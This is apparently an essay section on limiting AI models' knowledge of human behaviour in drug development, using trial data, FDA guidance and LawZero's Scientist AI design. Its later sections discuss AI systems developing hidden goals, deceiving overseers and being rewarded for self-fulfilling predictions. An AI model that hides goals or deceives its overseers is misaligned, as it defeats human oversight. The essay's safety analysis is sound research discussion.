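The guidance, which was informed by more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, was still a draft in mid-2026 (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*). In January 2026 the FDA and EMA published ten shared principles for AI in drug development. The same month, ICH adopted a guideline on models in drug development, including AI, under which sponsors should describe the limits of their training data (Crowell & Moring, *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences*, 2026). A sponsor using an AI trained without behavioral data would have a large,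 deliberate gap to describe. How quickly the FDA will move is uncertain, because its commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left (Bilodeau, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026).

Another FDA draft may matter more for an AI that knows only biology. Companies have usually had to show that a drug works in two good trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a shift in June towards one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include evidence about the drug's biological mechanism. The confirmatory evidence has to be as convincing as a second trial would have been. In Sertkaya and Berger's cost model, dropping one Phase 3 trial without changing the others would save about $72 million per approval, or 8% of the expected capitalized cost.

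Language models are taking over the paperwork. Ben Liu, the head of Formation Bio, told Perrigo that a drug company might one day need 100 people instead of 100,000 if AI did most of the knowledge work. The FDA's own language model, Elsa, helps its staff write and summarize reports. The 2025 guidance does not cover using AI to draft a submission, provided this doesn't affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results. If one language model drafts a submission and another summarizes it for the reviewer, both have learned from human writing what a convincing report looks like, so a polished summary is weaker evidence that the drug is good. This is a mild version of the loss of independent audit that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

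### The objection from training data

The best argument against keeping an AI away from human behavior concerns its training data more than its tasks. If Teslo is right that AI needs data from human trials to design much better drugs, it will have to learn from data on people who skip doses, hope for relief and drop out early, and so it will also learn something about people.

Here are five invented participants in a trial of a painkiller. A lower symptom score is better.

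| Participant | Dose assigned | Drug level | Change in symptom score | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 mg | 100 | −12 | |
| B | 24 mg | 0 | −9 | |
| C | 24 mg | 110 | −2 (week 6) | Nausea |
| D | Placebo | 0 | −8 | |
| E | Placebo | 0 | −1 (week 4) | "Personal reasons" |

**Dose assigned.** The trial assigned doses at random, so this column contains nothing about the participants. It does reflect the investigators' view of which dose was worth trying. It also makes the other columns usable, because only random assignment allows a fair comparison.

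**Drug level.** This is a bodily measurement, and for A and C it shows how fast the body clears the drug. B's level is zero. Nobody's liver removes a drug that completely between daily tablets when everyone else has a level near 100, so B almost certainly did not take it. Her laboratory result is therefore evidence of her behavior, obtained without asking her.

B's and D's symptom scores improved by 9 and 8 points with no drug in their blood. So perhaps 4 points of A's 12-point improvement came from the drug, and the other 8 from recovery, expectation and the way people use the scale. With real data, the AI would need hundreds of rows to estimate this split, and in doing so it would learn roughly how much people improve on an inert tablet.

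C's entry under reason for leaving is useful to a chemist, who might be able to make a molecule that causes less nausea. E's entry doesn't make clear why E left.

If the developers keep only drug levels and laboratory values, they lose the random assignment, and B, who was assigned the drug but did not take it, looks the same as a participant on placebo. The AI would then compare people who took the drug with people who did not, which is the mistake that the Coronary Drug Project exposed. The developers should keep the assigned dose, but an AI could then compare it with the drug level to tell who skipped tablets. In VOICE, it would have seen that most of the women did.

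They also lose the symptoms. This hardly matters for a blood-pressure drug, since the outcome is a measurement of the body, but for a painkiller the AI would have no outcome left to learn from. Without patients' reasons for leaving the trial, it would also miss side effects that no routine blood test detects. An AI that saw only weights and blood results from the survodutide trial might go on proposing molecules that nauseate people.

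As a compromise, the staff could simplify the table before the AI sees it. They could replace the reasons for leaving with a yes or no for nausea, and the individual scores with the average difference between the groups. For a trial with the same effect and size as the running example, the AI would receive an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with a typical error of 0.11, and no record of how any one person behaved.

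The drawback is that an average hides patterns. If a quarter of the participants carry a gene variant that lets the drug work, and it helps them by 1.2 standard deviations and the others not at all, the average benefit is still 0.3. Staff could supply a separate average for each variant, but they would have to guess which variants to ask about, and much of the reason to use an AI is to find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

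### Usefulness and implicit human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call one difficulty with AI that doesn't model people "usefulness". Such a system can't work out what people want from it, so somebody has to turn each useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. Drug development is better prepared for this than most fields. "Find a molecule that lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg at a level that leaves liver enzymes alone" is such a task, and doctors and regulators took decades to agree that it was worthwhile. Nobody has an equivalent for chronic pain. A company can ask for a molecule that blocks a particular receptor, but it most needs to know whether blocking that receptor relieves pain.

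The other difficulty, "implicit human models", is that even a task that doesn't involve people contains information about the people who set it. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a set of puzzles, which reveals something about its designers. Similarly, a request for a once-daily tablet implies that patients have daily routines, and a limit on its size implies that they have to swallow it. This information seems harmless, since it would not help a system deceive anyone. Five rows of dropout data are not much worse. The records of 13 million patients that Medidata says it can draw on would be much riskier, especially with doctors' notes attached, because they describe at length what people hide, believe and put up with.

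That makes the choice a matter of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant advised against this, arguing that developers should decide early whether a system models people, and then do it either very well or not at all. They were writing about a single powerful system, though. A drug company could limit the AI that designs its molecules to biology and averages, and leave forecasts of dropout and placebo response to small regressions or its own staff.

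Competition makes this harder to sustain. The two authors also warned that systems that model people may perform better. If a rival trains on the full records and finds the gene variant first, a company that withheld its own records will be under pressure to use them. Nobody seems to have tested how often that would happen. A fair test would train two drug-design systems, one on full trial records and one on group averages, and compare their candidates in later trials.

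### Removing goals instead of knowledge

Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero, avoids the problem of filtering. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's power into its available actions, its goals and its intelligence, and want to limit only the actions and goals. The system would model everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior", and one of their sample questions for it is whether a drug will treat a lung disease.

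Scientist AI's treatment of evidence fits clinical trials well. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that developers would sort the training data into facts, such as direct measurements, and communication acts, which record only that someone said something. A blood test result would count as a fact, while a participant's statement that she took her tablets on six of the last seven days would be recorded as her report, which may or may not be true. In VOICE, a system trained this way could have learned to discount what participants said in interviews.

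LawZero guards against hidden goals with a training rule called consequence-invariance. The training signal may not depend on what happens in the world after the system gives an answer, so training never rewards the system for steering events. For example, if a forecaster predicts that a trial will fail, the sponsor may cut the recruitment budget and cause the failure. A forecaster trained on its record of being right could be rewarded for such self-fulfilling predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking instead what would happen if the system gave each possible answer, but they say that getting accurate replies is still an open problem.

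The two designs differ most in the final safety check. Before releasing an answer, Scientist AI would estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harm, for example by helping someone make a toxin. To do this, it would have to predict what people will do with the answer. A system without human models could not make this check, so its developers would have to decide in advance which questions it should refuse.

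If Scientist AI turned out to have goals, it would combine them with a detailed understanding of the people overseeing it, whereas a human-model-free AI that developed goals would know less about whom to deceive and how. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues for a mathematical limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but LawZero says the assumptions behind its proposal still need testing. Scientist AI would be more useful to the sponsor of a painkiller trial, since it could help forecast dropout and placebo response. But LawZero may not offer those forecasts to everyone. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that users of a public version should not be able to ask about the behavior of agents, and a strict filter would also block questions about how many participants will quit.

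### An antibiotic and a painkiller

How much an AI without models of people could contribute after the first dose depends heavily on the disease. It could contribute more to a trial of an antibiotic that nurses give by drip for a severe infection than to a trial of a tablet for chronic back pain.

| Step | Antibiotic in hospital | Tablet for chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a dose | Compare the blood level with the level that stops the bacteria in a dish | Compare the blood level with patients' ratings |
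| Taking the drug | A nurse gives every dose | The patient takes it at home for months |
| Measuring the result | Test for the bacteria, count deaths | Ask the patient for a number from 0 to 10 |
| Comparison group | An existing antibiotic | Usually a placebo, with a large response |
| Leaving early | Uncommon during a stay of a few days | Common, from side effects or disappointment |

The antibiotic targets the bacterium, which behaves much the same in a dish as in a patient. An AI could design the compound, predict from animal and Phase 1 data how long its level will stay high enough, and choose the dose. If the existing drug cures 85% of patients and the new one is just as good, a trial needs about 201 people per group to show, with 80% power, that the new drug is no more than 10 percentage points worse, and missed doses don't increase that number.

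People still have to do the parts that involve patients. In an antibiotic trial, a doctor must get consent quickly from someone with a high fever, or from a relative, ideally before the patient takes another antibiotic that could affect the result. If patients take the rest of the course at home, some will stop once they feel better.

For the painkiller, missed doses and unreliable pain scores could nearly triple the size of the trial. The AI could still design a molecule that reaches the right nerve and binds to its receptor, and predict the dose from blood levels. It could also turn a tablet into a monthly injection, which would remove most of the missed doses and cut the larger trial roughly in half. But it could not discover by itself that it had chosen the wrong receptor. To find that out, the sponsor would have to run a trial, ask several hundred people to rate their back pain, and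 give the AI the average.
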